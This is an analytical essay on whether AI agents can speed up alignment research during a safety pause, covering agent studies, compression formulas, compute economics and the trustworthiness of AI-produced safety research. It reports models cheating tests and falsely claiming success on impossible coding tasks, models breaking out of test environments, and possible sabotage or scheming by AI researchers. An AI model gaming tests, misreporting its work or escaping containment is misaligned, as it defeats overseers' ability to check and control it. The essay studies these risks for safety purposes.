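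The later version of the paper dropped "reliably" from its title and added "well-characterized," meaning that researchers can already describe and measure the failure. The narrower claim fits the evidence, because an agent without a benchmark has no score to improve. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may only show up when a model works on its own for days, which makes every test slow.

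The paper's deception benchmarks test whether a model will lie under pressure, but a model that passed could still be scheming. The first version of the paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version says only that fixes are judged by benchmarks chosen in advance. People chose those benchmarks, so the quality of the results depends on their judgment about what to measure.

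### Questions without a score

In the independent test that Clark reported, agents worked on the research questions from two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the attempts. The agents ran on the same model as in the August study, but had no benchmark to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this a shadow evaluation. The agents can't look up the answers because the papers are unpublished, and the reviewers have spent months on the same questions.

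One of the two questions, from a paper involving the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far researchers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for analyzing tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, internet access and extra computing credit. On the usual conference scale of 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the data paper a 1.

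The agents handled the engineering without help, except for a bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also started with sensible ideas, which the human authors recognized as similar to their own early ideas.

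The agents made poor decisions when those ideas ran into problems. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests with artificial data, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Both agents' AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

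The persona agent did produce one small result relevant to alignment. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent used a real dataset, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes to data, but it otherwise failed in much the same way. It also spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

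There are reasons besides the small sample to be cautious about these results. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model and plans to try newer ones. But overly strict reviewing would not explain why the agents abandoned ideas after a few hours and left money unspent.

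The August study used the same model as the shadow evaluation, and its agents also ran short experiments that used little compute and discarded most of their ideas. But after every 30 minutes of training, they got a score that showed whether they were getting closer, while the agents in the shadow evaluation had to judge that for themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different software and a conference paper has to be original as well as correct, but it suggests that the agents in the August study relied on benchmarks for much of the judgment they lacked.

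### Who designs the test

Wen and colleagues expect the main limit on alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If agents could design those too, people would have much less left to do. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta paper published on October 30 (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tests whether they can. The benchmarks in the paper measure research skills rather than alignment, but the task of turning a vague concern into a fair and difficult test is much the same.

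Li and colleagues had an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create a benchmark of ten tasks and improve it over ten rounds. After each round, the agent received other AI agents' results on the tasks and criticism from an AI judge that looked for leaked answers, impossible tasks and similar defects. The researchers varied how much human help the agent got: none, a single sentence on what to measure, or detailed instructions with a selection of source material.

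The agent could run the whole process by itself, but the benchmark it produced was too easy. Muse Spark scored 90 out of 100 on it, and Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the process, scored 98. With detailed human instructions, the agent built a benchmark on whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the reviewers' objections. Muse Spark scored 43.5 on it and Opus 5 scored 65.9. A one-sentence instruction helped much less, with Muse Spark scoring 84.4 and Opus 5 scoring 83.1.

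Human advice also helped when an agent got stuck. Li and colleagues split one run after its fifth round and gave one copy three instructions about how to build the tasks, without changing what the tasks measured. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the advised copy's benchmark and 88.1 on the benchmark from the copy that continued alone.

The experiment's condition without human help was a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject, so part of the difference may come from the subject. Detailed instructions always came with selected sources, and either could account for most of their combined effect. Even together, they didn't always produce a hard test. Opus 5 still scored 84.4 on a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that others have already tried and abandoned.

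Li and colleagues conclude that co-research, in which people and agents work together, still gets better results than agents alone, though they expect this to change as models improve. They say nobody yet knows how to delegate the decision about which problems are worth making difficult.

### What agents can do without people

Agents can run experiments, and did so in all four studies, including the one whose papers the reviewers rejected. Most of this work used small models and training runs of a few hours at most, so it is weaker evidence about experiments on the largest models.

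AI systems can also propose methods that work, if they have a trustworthy score for checking which ones do. Without such a score, their first ideas are reasonable, but they are bad at finding better ones when those fail.

Nobody has shown that agents can reliably interpret their results. In the Anthropic studies, agents diagnosed failed runs and worked out which parts of a method mattered, but the benchmark determined whether the method succeeded. In the shadow evaluation, agents had to draw the conclusion themselves. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on data detection, objected that the agent had concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed, which he called "a huge leap." Nguyen caught this mistake, but a reviewer might miss subtler ones.

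People still choose most of the research questions. They chose the problem and the measure of success in both Anthropic studies, and the question in the shadow evaluation. When Meta's agent chose its own question, it produced a test that other AI systems could already pass.

A developer entering a safety window with agents like these could have them work on every known fault for which it has good tests, and expect useful training methods within days. But it could not yet expect them to find out whether a model has hidden goals, a fuzzy task that lacks clear criteria for success and on which experts may disagree. Anthropic says alignment research involves fuzzy tasks more often than capability research does. If so, the agents available in 2026 would speed up capability work more than safety work, as Leike feared in 2022.

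Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its first study partly because it might help with research whose quality is hard to check. If agents found a method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train AI systems to judge such research, even though the human teachers judge it imperfectly. When the best method so far was moved from chat replies to code, where answers are easy to check, it recovered less than half the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels.

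## Whether more AI labor shortens years of safety research to months

Plan C gives a company two to nine months for its pause. Nobody knows how much alignment research the company would have to finish in that time. The compression factor is the calendar time that research would take at the present pace, divided by the time it takes with AI labor. If the work would take people three years at their present pace, the company needs a compression factor of six to finish in six months.

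Anthropic's agents trained out known faults within two days, but they worked on short tasks with a score to guide them. A three-year research program also involves long experiments and changes of direction, so speeding it up by a factor of six may be harder than the agents' result suggests.

### More output and less time

A company can multiply its research output without finishing any single project sooner. Suppose an alignment team trains a model for two weeks and then tests whether it has learned to deceive. With ten times as many chips and AI researchers, the team can run ten of these experiments at once, but it still has to wait two weeks for the first result.

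More AI labor saves time if the experiments are independent. If each experiment takes two weeks, a team comparing ten training methods can run them all at once and finish in two weeks instead of twenty. But if the team finds deception, designs a remedy and then has to check whether the model has learned to get around it, each round depends on the one before. Ten two-week rounds take twenty weeks with any number of researchers.

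Anthropic's agents got through so many methods in two days only because each training run took half an hour.

### The compression formula

Let s be the share of the work that AI cannot speed up, measured by the calendar time it takes today. (This s has nothing to do with the one in the formula for spending a lead.) If AI makes everything else k times faster, then

compression factor = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

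With s = 0.2 and k = 30, a fifth of a 36-month research program does not speed up and still takes 7.2 months. AI does the other 28.8 months of work 30 times faster, in about one month. The whole program therefore takes about 8.2 months, a compression factor of only 4.4.

The table shows how many months the same 36 months of research would take under other assumptions.

| Share AI cannot speed up | Rest 3 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 30 times faster | Rest takes no time |
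|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 14.4 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 40% | 21.6 | 16.6 | 15.1 | 14.4 |

To finish the program in six months, the slow share s must be below about 14% if AI speeds up the rest of the work 30-fold (k = 30), and below 17% even if AI does the rest instantly. This is why Leike wanted to automate 99% of tasks or more. If AI only triples the pace of the rest, the program takes at least a year however small s is, which is longer than any pause under Plan C.

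The formula assumes that the slow and fast parts happen one after the other. If AI researchers can do their part while a long experiment runs, the program in the example takes closer to 7.2 months than 8.2.

Any value of s for alignment research is a guess. Even for AI research as a whole, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will delay the rest.

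### What makes the slow share shrink

Part of the slow share is work that only people can do, and this part should shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of AI research in which better technology has two effects. AI gets more research done with each unit of compute, which roughly corresponds to a higher k in the compression formula, and fewer tasks remain that only humans can do, which corresponds to a lower s.

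In the example, halving s to 10% shortens the developer's program from 8.2 months to 4.7, while doubling k to 60 shortens it only to 7.7.

This is a problem for Plan C, because the company stops raising general capability during the pause. It can still raise k by making its models more efficient, but only narrow improvements can lower s. If the company pauses while s is 20%, this program will take at least 7.2 months no matter how many AI researchers it adds. That is a reason to pause later, despite the added risk.

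Waiting for experiments is the other main part of the slow share. According to Chan and colleagues, training a frontier model can take three months or more, so two such runs in a row would use up a six-month pause. A company can often avoid this wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again, though Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far this can go.

Relying on existing models also limits what the company can study. It can find out in hours whether further training removes a known fault. But to learn whether different pretraining data would have kept a model from scheming, it has to pretrain new models, and small ones may not be capable enough to scheme.

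### When more researchers add less

AI labor should be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas leading developers now employ thousands. But researchers working in parallel may duplicate one another's efforts, and some of the most valuable work is hard to divide.

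In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) represent this penalty with an exponent, λ, that is at most 1. The pace of progress is proportional to resources raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the resources doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, the pace grows as the square root of resources, so a thousand times as much labor makes research about 32 times faster.

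Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of safety research grows with the square root of the resources put into it. A company that raises its safety share from 5% to 50% then uses ten times the resources but speeds the work up only 3.2 times. Giving safety all its compute would make the pace 4.5 times the original. A tenfold speedup would take 100 times the original resources, which is five times all the compute the company owns. With a milder penalty (λ = 0.7 instead of 0.5), going from 5% to 50% would make the work five times faster.

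For the same reason, capability research slows by less than the cut in its resources. If its share falls tenfold, from 50% to 5%, its pace falls to about a third of what it was. Because pace is not proportional to resources, a full stop and a partial slowdown yield different amounts of safety work.

If the pace of research scales with the square root of resources, a leading company that moves half its resources from capabilities to safety keeps 71% of its capability pace. A four-month lead over a rival at full speed then lasts almost 14 months. Safety work also proceeds at 71% of its maximum pace, so in that time the company completes as much of it as an all-out effort would in 9.7 months. Stopping capability work entirely would allow only four months of all-out safety work before the rival caught up. But with the half split, the leader's capabilities also advance by 9.7 months of normal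 progress, which is acceptable only if the next systems are not dangerous in themselves.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further and claims that a talented newcomer to alignment usually starts a new line of research and does little to speed up the existing ones. If so, adding researchers makes a solution more likely but doesn't make it arrive sooner. Suppose each line of research takes three years and has an independent 10% chance of solving the problem. Ten lines would give a 65% chance and twenty an 88% chance, but a solution would still take three years.

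The claim that adding researchers does little to shorten research is more plausible for conceptual work than for engineering, where a team can divide up the experiments. But AI can also increase the speed of each researcher. If an AI system could do a leading theorist's thinking 30 times as fast, it would finish three years of work in little more than a month, even working alone. Copies of one model may also find it easier than people do to work on the same idea, since they start with the same knowledge and inclinations.

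These replies assume that the AI system has a good line of research to follow. In the independent test with unpublished papers, agents settled on or rejected approaches within hours. Anthropic's nine agents soon settled on similar ideas when nobody gave them different starting points. Soares thinks human researchers spread out too much, but AI researchers may have the opposite problem, and a thousand copies of one model might explore little more than one would.

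### Dividing compute between AI researchers and experiments

A safety team has to decide how much of its compute should run AI researchers and how much should run their experiments. Suppose it gives a fraction x of its chips to AI researchers and the rest to experiments, and that

progress = x^a × (1 − x)^(1 − a).

The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much progress depends on labor. With 1% more AI researchers, the team makes about a% more progress. Let x be the share of chips that run AI researchers, with the rest running experiments. If x is too low, the experiment chips sit idle because nobody has designed the next experiment, and if x is too high, AI researchers sit idle waiting for results. Progress is greatest when x = a, because one more chip would then add the same amount in either use.

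*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for AI research in general. When an organization allocates its budget optimally, each input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input.

If a is 0.4, a team with 1,000 chips should use 400 to run AI researchers and 600 for experiments. An even split would reduce its progress by only 2%, but a split of 900 to 100 in favor of AI researchers would reduce it by more than half. So the team only needs to get the split roughly right. Diminishing returns to the whole budget would lower total progress but would not change the best split.

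This function assumes that AI researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by planning them better. Suppose instead that they can't, and that each experiment takes nine chips plus one for the AI researcher running it. If a new model does the researcher's job on half a chip, the team can run only 5% more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which assumption is more accurate. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how far companies shifted from staff to compute as compute became cheaper relative to pay. Economists express the result as an elasticity of substitution, which is zero if neither input can replace the other and above 1 if they replace each other easily.

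Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labor can replace compute fairly easily. But frontier models keep growing, so the same amount of compute can run fewer full-size experiments. When they accounted for this by counting the near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that extra labor would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

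Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which estimate is right. Both use only 27 yearly observations and assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's results could still hold if the assumed ratio was wrong but the true ratio stayed constant. They acknowledge that if it changed a lot over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

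When its models become cheaper to run, a safety team should move more of its budget to AI researchers if their labor easily replaces experiments, and put the savings into experiments if it doesn't. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much companies spend on running AI researchers, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has shifted too much compute to this use or too little.

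Safety research probably includes some work limited by labor and some limited by compute. A team can study a known fault in small models with little compute, so extra labor should speed up that work considerably. To test whether the company's best system is scheming, the team has to run that system and perhaps retrain it. A pause in frontier training helps with these tests, because near-frontier experiments stop needing more compute when the frontier stops advancing. It also frees the chips that would have trained the next model.

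### What researchers expect from abundant labor

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that Forethought, a research organization, held in March 2024 with five AI researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human, giving their company 900 times as much cognitive labor. The interviewees estimated that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were.

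Most of them thought the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for compute. They thought AI labor could get more out of the same chips by catching subtle mistakes, stopping failed runs early and choosing experiments more carefully, but disagreed about how much this would help. One argued that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit further improvement. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection could find more of them. A third expected large gains from coordination, since AI workers might cooperate better if they shared the same weights.

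These estimates imply severe bottlenecks. In the compression formula, 900 times the labor makes research 20 times faster if about 5% of the work stays slow, and twice as fast if about 50% does. The equivalent exponent on labor is roughly 0.1 to 0.44, so extra labor speeds up research less than it would under a square root. Three years of research would take between about two months and a year and a half.

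The interviews were about capability research, and AI labor might speed up alignment research more. The researchers said that small experiments would gain more than large ones because most of the effort in small experiments goes into writing code. One added that lack of talent limits fine-tuning more than lack of compute does. Much alignment research consists of small experiments and fine-tuning. However, results from small experiments may not carry over to large models. One researcher gave the example of RLHF, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

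Two other features of the interviews suggest that the estimates are too high for a safety window. Forethought specified that the company had enough extra compute to run the AI copies without using its normal supply, but in a safety window AI researchers and experiments compete for the same chips. Forethought also recruited the five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

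Greenblatt has made a rough estimate for safety research itself. On assumptions he calls quite optimistic, AI systems might speed up research threefold for one year and tenfold for another. Without losses, those two years would produce 13 years' worth of research, 11 more than usual. He thinks delays in putting AI to use, the burden of safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might eliminate half of the benefit, leaving about six extra years.

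Completing eight years of research in two calendar years is a fourfold speedup. At that rate, a six-month pause allows two years of research and a nine-month pause allows three. The three-year program would therefore just fit into the longest pause under Plan C, though this relies on an estimate that Greenblatt considers optimistic.

### Gains measured in 2026

Putting AI to use can take longer than the pause. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured in merged pull requests (changes accepted into the company's code). Output barely changed when he announced the goal. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience, but the company didn't reach its goal until the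 tenth month.

A safety team at a leading AI company would start with better models and much more experience using them. But moving hundreds of people and thousands of agents from capability work to alignment would require the company to reorganize much of its research, which could take up a good part of a short pause.

Doubling the number of accepted changes also doesn't mean finishing a product in half the time. Each reviewer's load doubled, so some of the work moved from writing code to checking it. He and colleagues caution that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity, and that the size of the effect is uncertain because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

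Staff at AI companies report larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even if it is accurate, research as a whole speeds up less, because AI doesn't shorten experiments and other fixed delays. If those delays take up 40% of the time, a fourfold gain on the rest makes research 1.8 times faster.

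Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They roughly calculate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index requires about 15% more research effort, so each point must make research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If research productivity rose fourfold over that period, it rose by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the estimate is very uncertain and that the effect seems to be growing.

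Once AI has fully automated the research, the feedback may be much stronger. Using estimates from three subfields of AI research, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared. A rival at that speed would make six months of today's progress in under three weeks. So a lab that spends its lead on safety should measure that lead at the pace its rival will have reached by then, and it could be much shorter than it looks now.

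There is no comparable calculation for safety research. It would require a measure of overall progress in alignment, and existing benchmarks cover only particular faults.

### Which field speeds up first

AI labor might speed up safety research and still leave it further behind, if it speeds up capability research even more.

A 2026 forecast predicts which areas of research AI will speed up tenfold first. It rates five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher rating means the factor makes a speedup easier. The table gives the average rating for each group.

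| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labor matters more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering matters more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Company has an incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data for training AI | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

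After weighting, capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, so the forecast is that most capability research will speed up first. Scores range from 7.35 for agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, down to 4.04 for alignment theory. But the two groups overlap. Research on better pretraining algorithms scores only 5.37 because it needs so much compute, which puts it below interpretability, control and tests for dangerous capabilities.

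The forecast depends heavily on its weights. Safety research needs less compute, which almost makes up for its worse feedback. Doubling the weight on compute would reduce the gap between the averages from 1.24 points to 0.14. The forecaster spent about a week on the project, combined their own ratings with those of three AI models, and warns that the conclusions are very uncertain. The ratings also leave out how easily many researchers can share the work and how much of it has to wait for people.

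*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* predicts the same order because human researchers have improved AI capabilities quickly, while their progress on interpretability and prompt injection seems much more limited. The post says this is partly because capability research is easier to specify and check, and notes that AI already helps with chip design and generating training data.

The post compares alignment to digging through sand that may have bedrock beneath it. The sand stands for many small problems, which enough labor can clear, and the bedrock stands for problems that need a breakthrough. Bedrock would be part of s in the compression formula. Anthropic's agents have since greatly reduced prompt injection in small models, so AI labor can solve some of the small problems, but a developer can't tell from this result whether there are also problems that need a breakthrough.

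A commenter on the post replied that the order matters less if a company has a lead and is really trying to make the plan work, because it could hold back capability research until its systems are good enough at safety research. This is a fair reply for Plan C, but it assumes that the company can control those systems in the meantime.

The same commenter doubted that AI would speed up alignment research more than threefold, because skilled people would have to spend so much time telling good research from work that only looks good. With a threefold speedup, the three-year program would take a year. Another commenter expected AI to speed up experimental alignment research but not theory, and thought better tools could make checking much faster.

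The underlying disagreement is about how human and AI labor combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. In the additive model, total progress is human research plus AI research, so human work hardly matters once AI does 99% of the total. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, and progress depends on AI labor multiplied by human understanding, so a team that understands its problem half as well makes half as much progress with the same chips.

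A commenter on that post thought human supervision would not slow research for long. He expected safety to be the limit, because companies could not use their strongest models until they could oversee them better. If so, even a company with plenty of chips would have to do its alignment research with weaker models, and its compression factor would depend on what those models can do.

Companies have some control over which field speeds up first. The forecaster suggests that a company with a new model could let its safety researchers use it for a month before anyone uses it for capability research. If the model makes safety research four times faster, the company gets four months of safety work done in that month. Capability research would continue with the older model, so the company would lose less of its lead than in a full pause.

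## Whether humans can trust safety research done by AI

A company that finishes years' worth of alignment research in a few months still has to decide whether to believe the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the company could get this decision badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. The paper's four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

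### The assessment at the end of the research

Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. People and the current agent research how to align the next one, then produce an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely the next agent is to be safe (here, not scheming). If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

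The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a company gives each of a hundred systems a 1% chance of scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming. No company can check its calibration this way, because it will assess only a handful of systems and may not be able to recover from a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that safety research done by AI could look convincing but contain serious errors nobody has noticed. They argue that alignment research includes tasks people judge badly, that AI systems trained on those judgments will make errors reviewers tend to miss, and that no safe experiment will expose the errors afterward. The research could also fail openly, with the company knowing that nobody has found a way to align the next agent, or a misaligned AI researcher could sabotage it on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside to show that the plan can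 fail without it.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks don't, but they may still be easy to judge. For example, almost everyone can recognize a picture of a bus, even though few people could define exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they tend to err in the same direction.

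Every overall safety assessment involves at least two tasks of this kind. One is deciding what a test result implies about behavior outside the test. A company can't test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so it relies on substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on models with deliberately planted faults, and probes of a model's internal activity. If a model answers truthfully in 10,000 test conversations, someone still has to judge whether it would be truthful while running the company's research. The other task is combining many results into one estimate, which requires knowing how much the results depend on the same assumptions.

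Research that looks easy to check also involves judgment calls that are hard to check. For example, an AI agent that searches a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the scenarios, how to interpret the transcripts and what to report. People may check the code carefully without examining those choices.

Bowkis and colleagues support the claim about human judgment with an example from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. This shows that experts can share an error for a long time, though it also shows that they can correct it.

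Leike, now at Anthropic, gives more direct evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He writes that much of the company's 2025 research on supervising AI focused on hard fuzzy tasks, but that its researchers made little progress on them and don't really know why. His admission carries more weight because he is generally optimistic about alignment.

### Why reviewers would miss the errors

Human alignment researchers make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI research would be harder to find.

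The first is training. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle errors, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers find 100 errors and miss 100. If training on their verdicts then eliminates 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, reviewers of the next batch will find only 18 errors but still miss 82. The research will seem more than five times as reliable, although the number of hidden errors has fallen by less than a fifth.

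AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might put "scheming test" in the name of a file that the model under test can read, revealing what the researchers are looking for. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, and a test could leak information through such clues without any reviewer noticing.

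A third reason is that AI researchers are less independent of one another than human researchers are. Copies of one model share weights and training data, and different models trained against the same reward system can inherit the same bias. A commenter on Leike's post argues that science is trustworthy largely because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model loses much of that protection.

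The volume and difficulty of research done by AI also make its errors hard to find. When an assessment draws on thousands of papers, some of them can depend on each other in ways nobody has traced. The methods for aligning a system far smarter than people may rely on concepts people can't understand, in which case they can't find the errors at all.

Some of these problems would arise before others. The volume of research and the similarity of the researchers become problems as soon as a company uses many copies of one model. Arguments that humans cannot understand should be less of a problem during a pause at Min-H, the lowest capability level at which handoff would be possible. Leike expects that alignment researchers can understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, since it is in their own field.

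Tests of current AI systems give some evidence of bad research habits, such as misreporting work they couldn't do. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But researchers caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures don't measure how many errors reviewers miss. Measuring that would require planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers find.

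The damage would spread further if AI systems also designed the measures of success. People chose the benchmarks in Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers. If one agent proposed a flawed measure of honesty and a thousand others tried to improve scores on it, the flaw would affect all their results.

### No safe way to find out

In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. A false theory makes a bad prediction, or a product built on it fails. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the institute, Griffin explains that alignment researchers may not get this kind of correction because the most direct feedback is often the most dangerous to obtain. In medicine, for example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict what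 happens in the body.

Capability researchers can test their work more directly than alignment researchers can. A company that wants an AI system to make money can test it with a pretend trading account, then with a real one. The real account is riskier, but the company can learn from its losses and try again. A research idea may be hard to judge, but researchers can eventually see whether it raises benchmark scores. The equivalent test for alignment would be to deploy a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Alignment researchers have to use safer tests, and it is uncertain how well the results predict whether such a system would be safe.

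Capability is therefore easier to measure than alignment. Griffin adds that this concerns only whether the feedback can be gathered safely. A company can measure a capability gain safely and still have built a dangerous system.

How much this matters depends on how much AI changes from one generation to the next. If each system closely resembles the one before, people can learn how to handle it from earlier failures that they survived. OpenAI and Anthropic got such feedback in 2026, when they tightened their controls after their models broke out of test environments. But lessons from a system that people can contain may not apply to one that they can't. Griffin also contributed to the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so the two sources shouldn't count as independent support for the claim.

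### Ten tests with one flaw in common

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI systems work, for instance that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may fail.

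Suppose a company thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and gives it ten tests. A safe system would pass every test, while an unsafe one would have a one-in-three chance of passing each test, independently of the others. The probability that an unsafe system passes all ten is therefore (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. If the system passes all ten, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 50% to about 0.002%.

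Now add a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets an unsafe system pass all of them. Let q be the chance of a shared flaw and n the number of tests. An unsafe system passes everything with probability

L = q + (1 − q) × (1/3)^n,

and, starting from even odds, the remaining chance that the system is unsafe is L / (1 + L). With q = 0.05 and n = 10, that chance is about 4.8%, some 2,800 times as high as before.

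| Tests passed | Chance the system is unsafe, with independent tests | Chance the system is unsafe, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 27% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 4.8% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 4.8% |

After about five tests, further tests of the same kind hardly lower the risk. If a thousand AI researchers ran a thousand more tests and the system passed them all, the risk would still be about 4.8%. A company that treated the tests as independent would report that the system was almost perfectly safe.

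Using different kinds of tests helps much more. Suppose the company divides the ten tests into two groups of five that rest on unrelated assumptions, each with its own 5% chance of a shared flaw. An unsafe system now has to pass both groups, so the remaining risk falls to about 0.3%. A company should therefore value a new method of testing far more than another hundred uses of an old one. But it is hard to know whether the assumptions are unrelated. Two methods that look different may still fail together because the same model designed both, or because both depend on an unstated belief about what AI systems can do.

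Engineers and forecasters have dealt with correlated evidence before. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how each piece of evidence depends on the others. These can represent known dependencies. For unknown ones, a company can only guess at q, and that guess determines most of the answer.

### How automation can fail, according to Carlsmith

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, although his list of possible failures is longer. His goal is Leike's minimal viable product, which he takes to mean AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. A company might build such a system and still fail, either because no amount of human-level research is enough or because the company doesn't devote enough time, compute and staff to the work.

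A company might also never get good safety research from its AI systems, even if they are capable enough. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Someone also has to do the tedious work of adapting AI systems to the job. Above all, people may be unable to tell whether the output is any good. An AI system doing research might exploit its evaluators' biases, cheat on the measure of success, or produce work they don't know how to judge.

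Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate work. A reader judging a string theory textbook can study its claims, or can ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. People rely on the second method more than they may notice. They usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do honest research. They have weaker evidence about an AI system's intentions, so they need to examine its output more closely.

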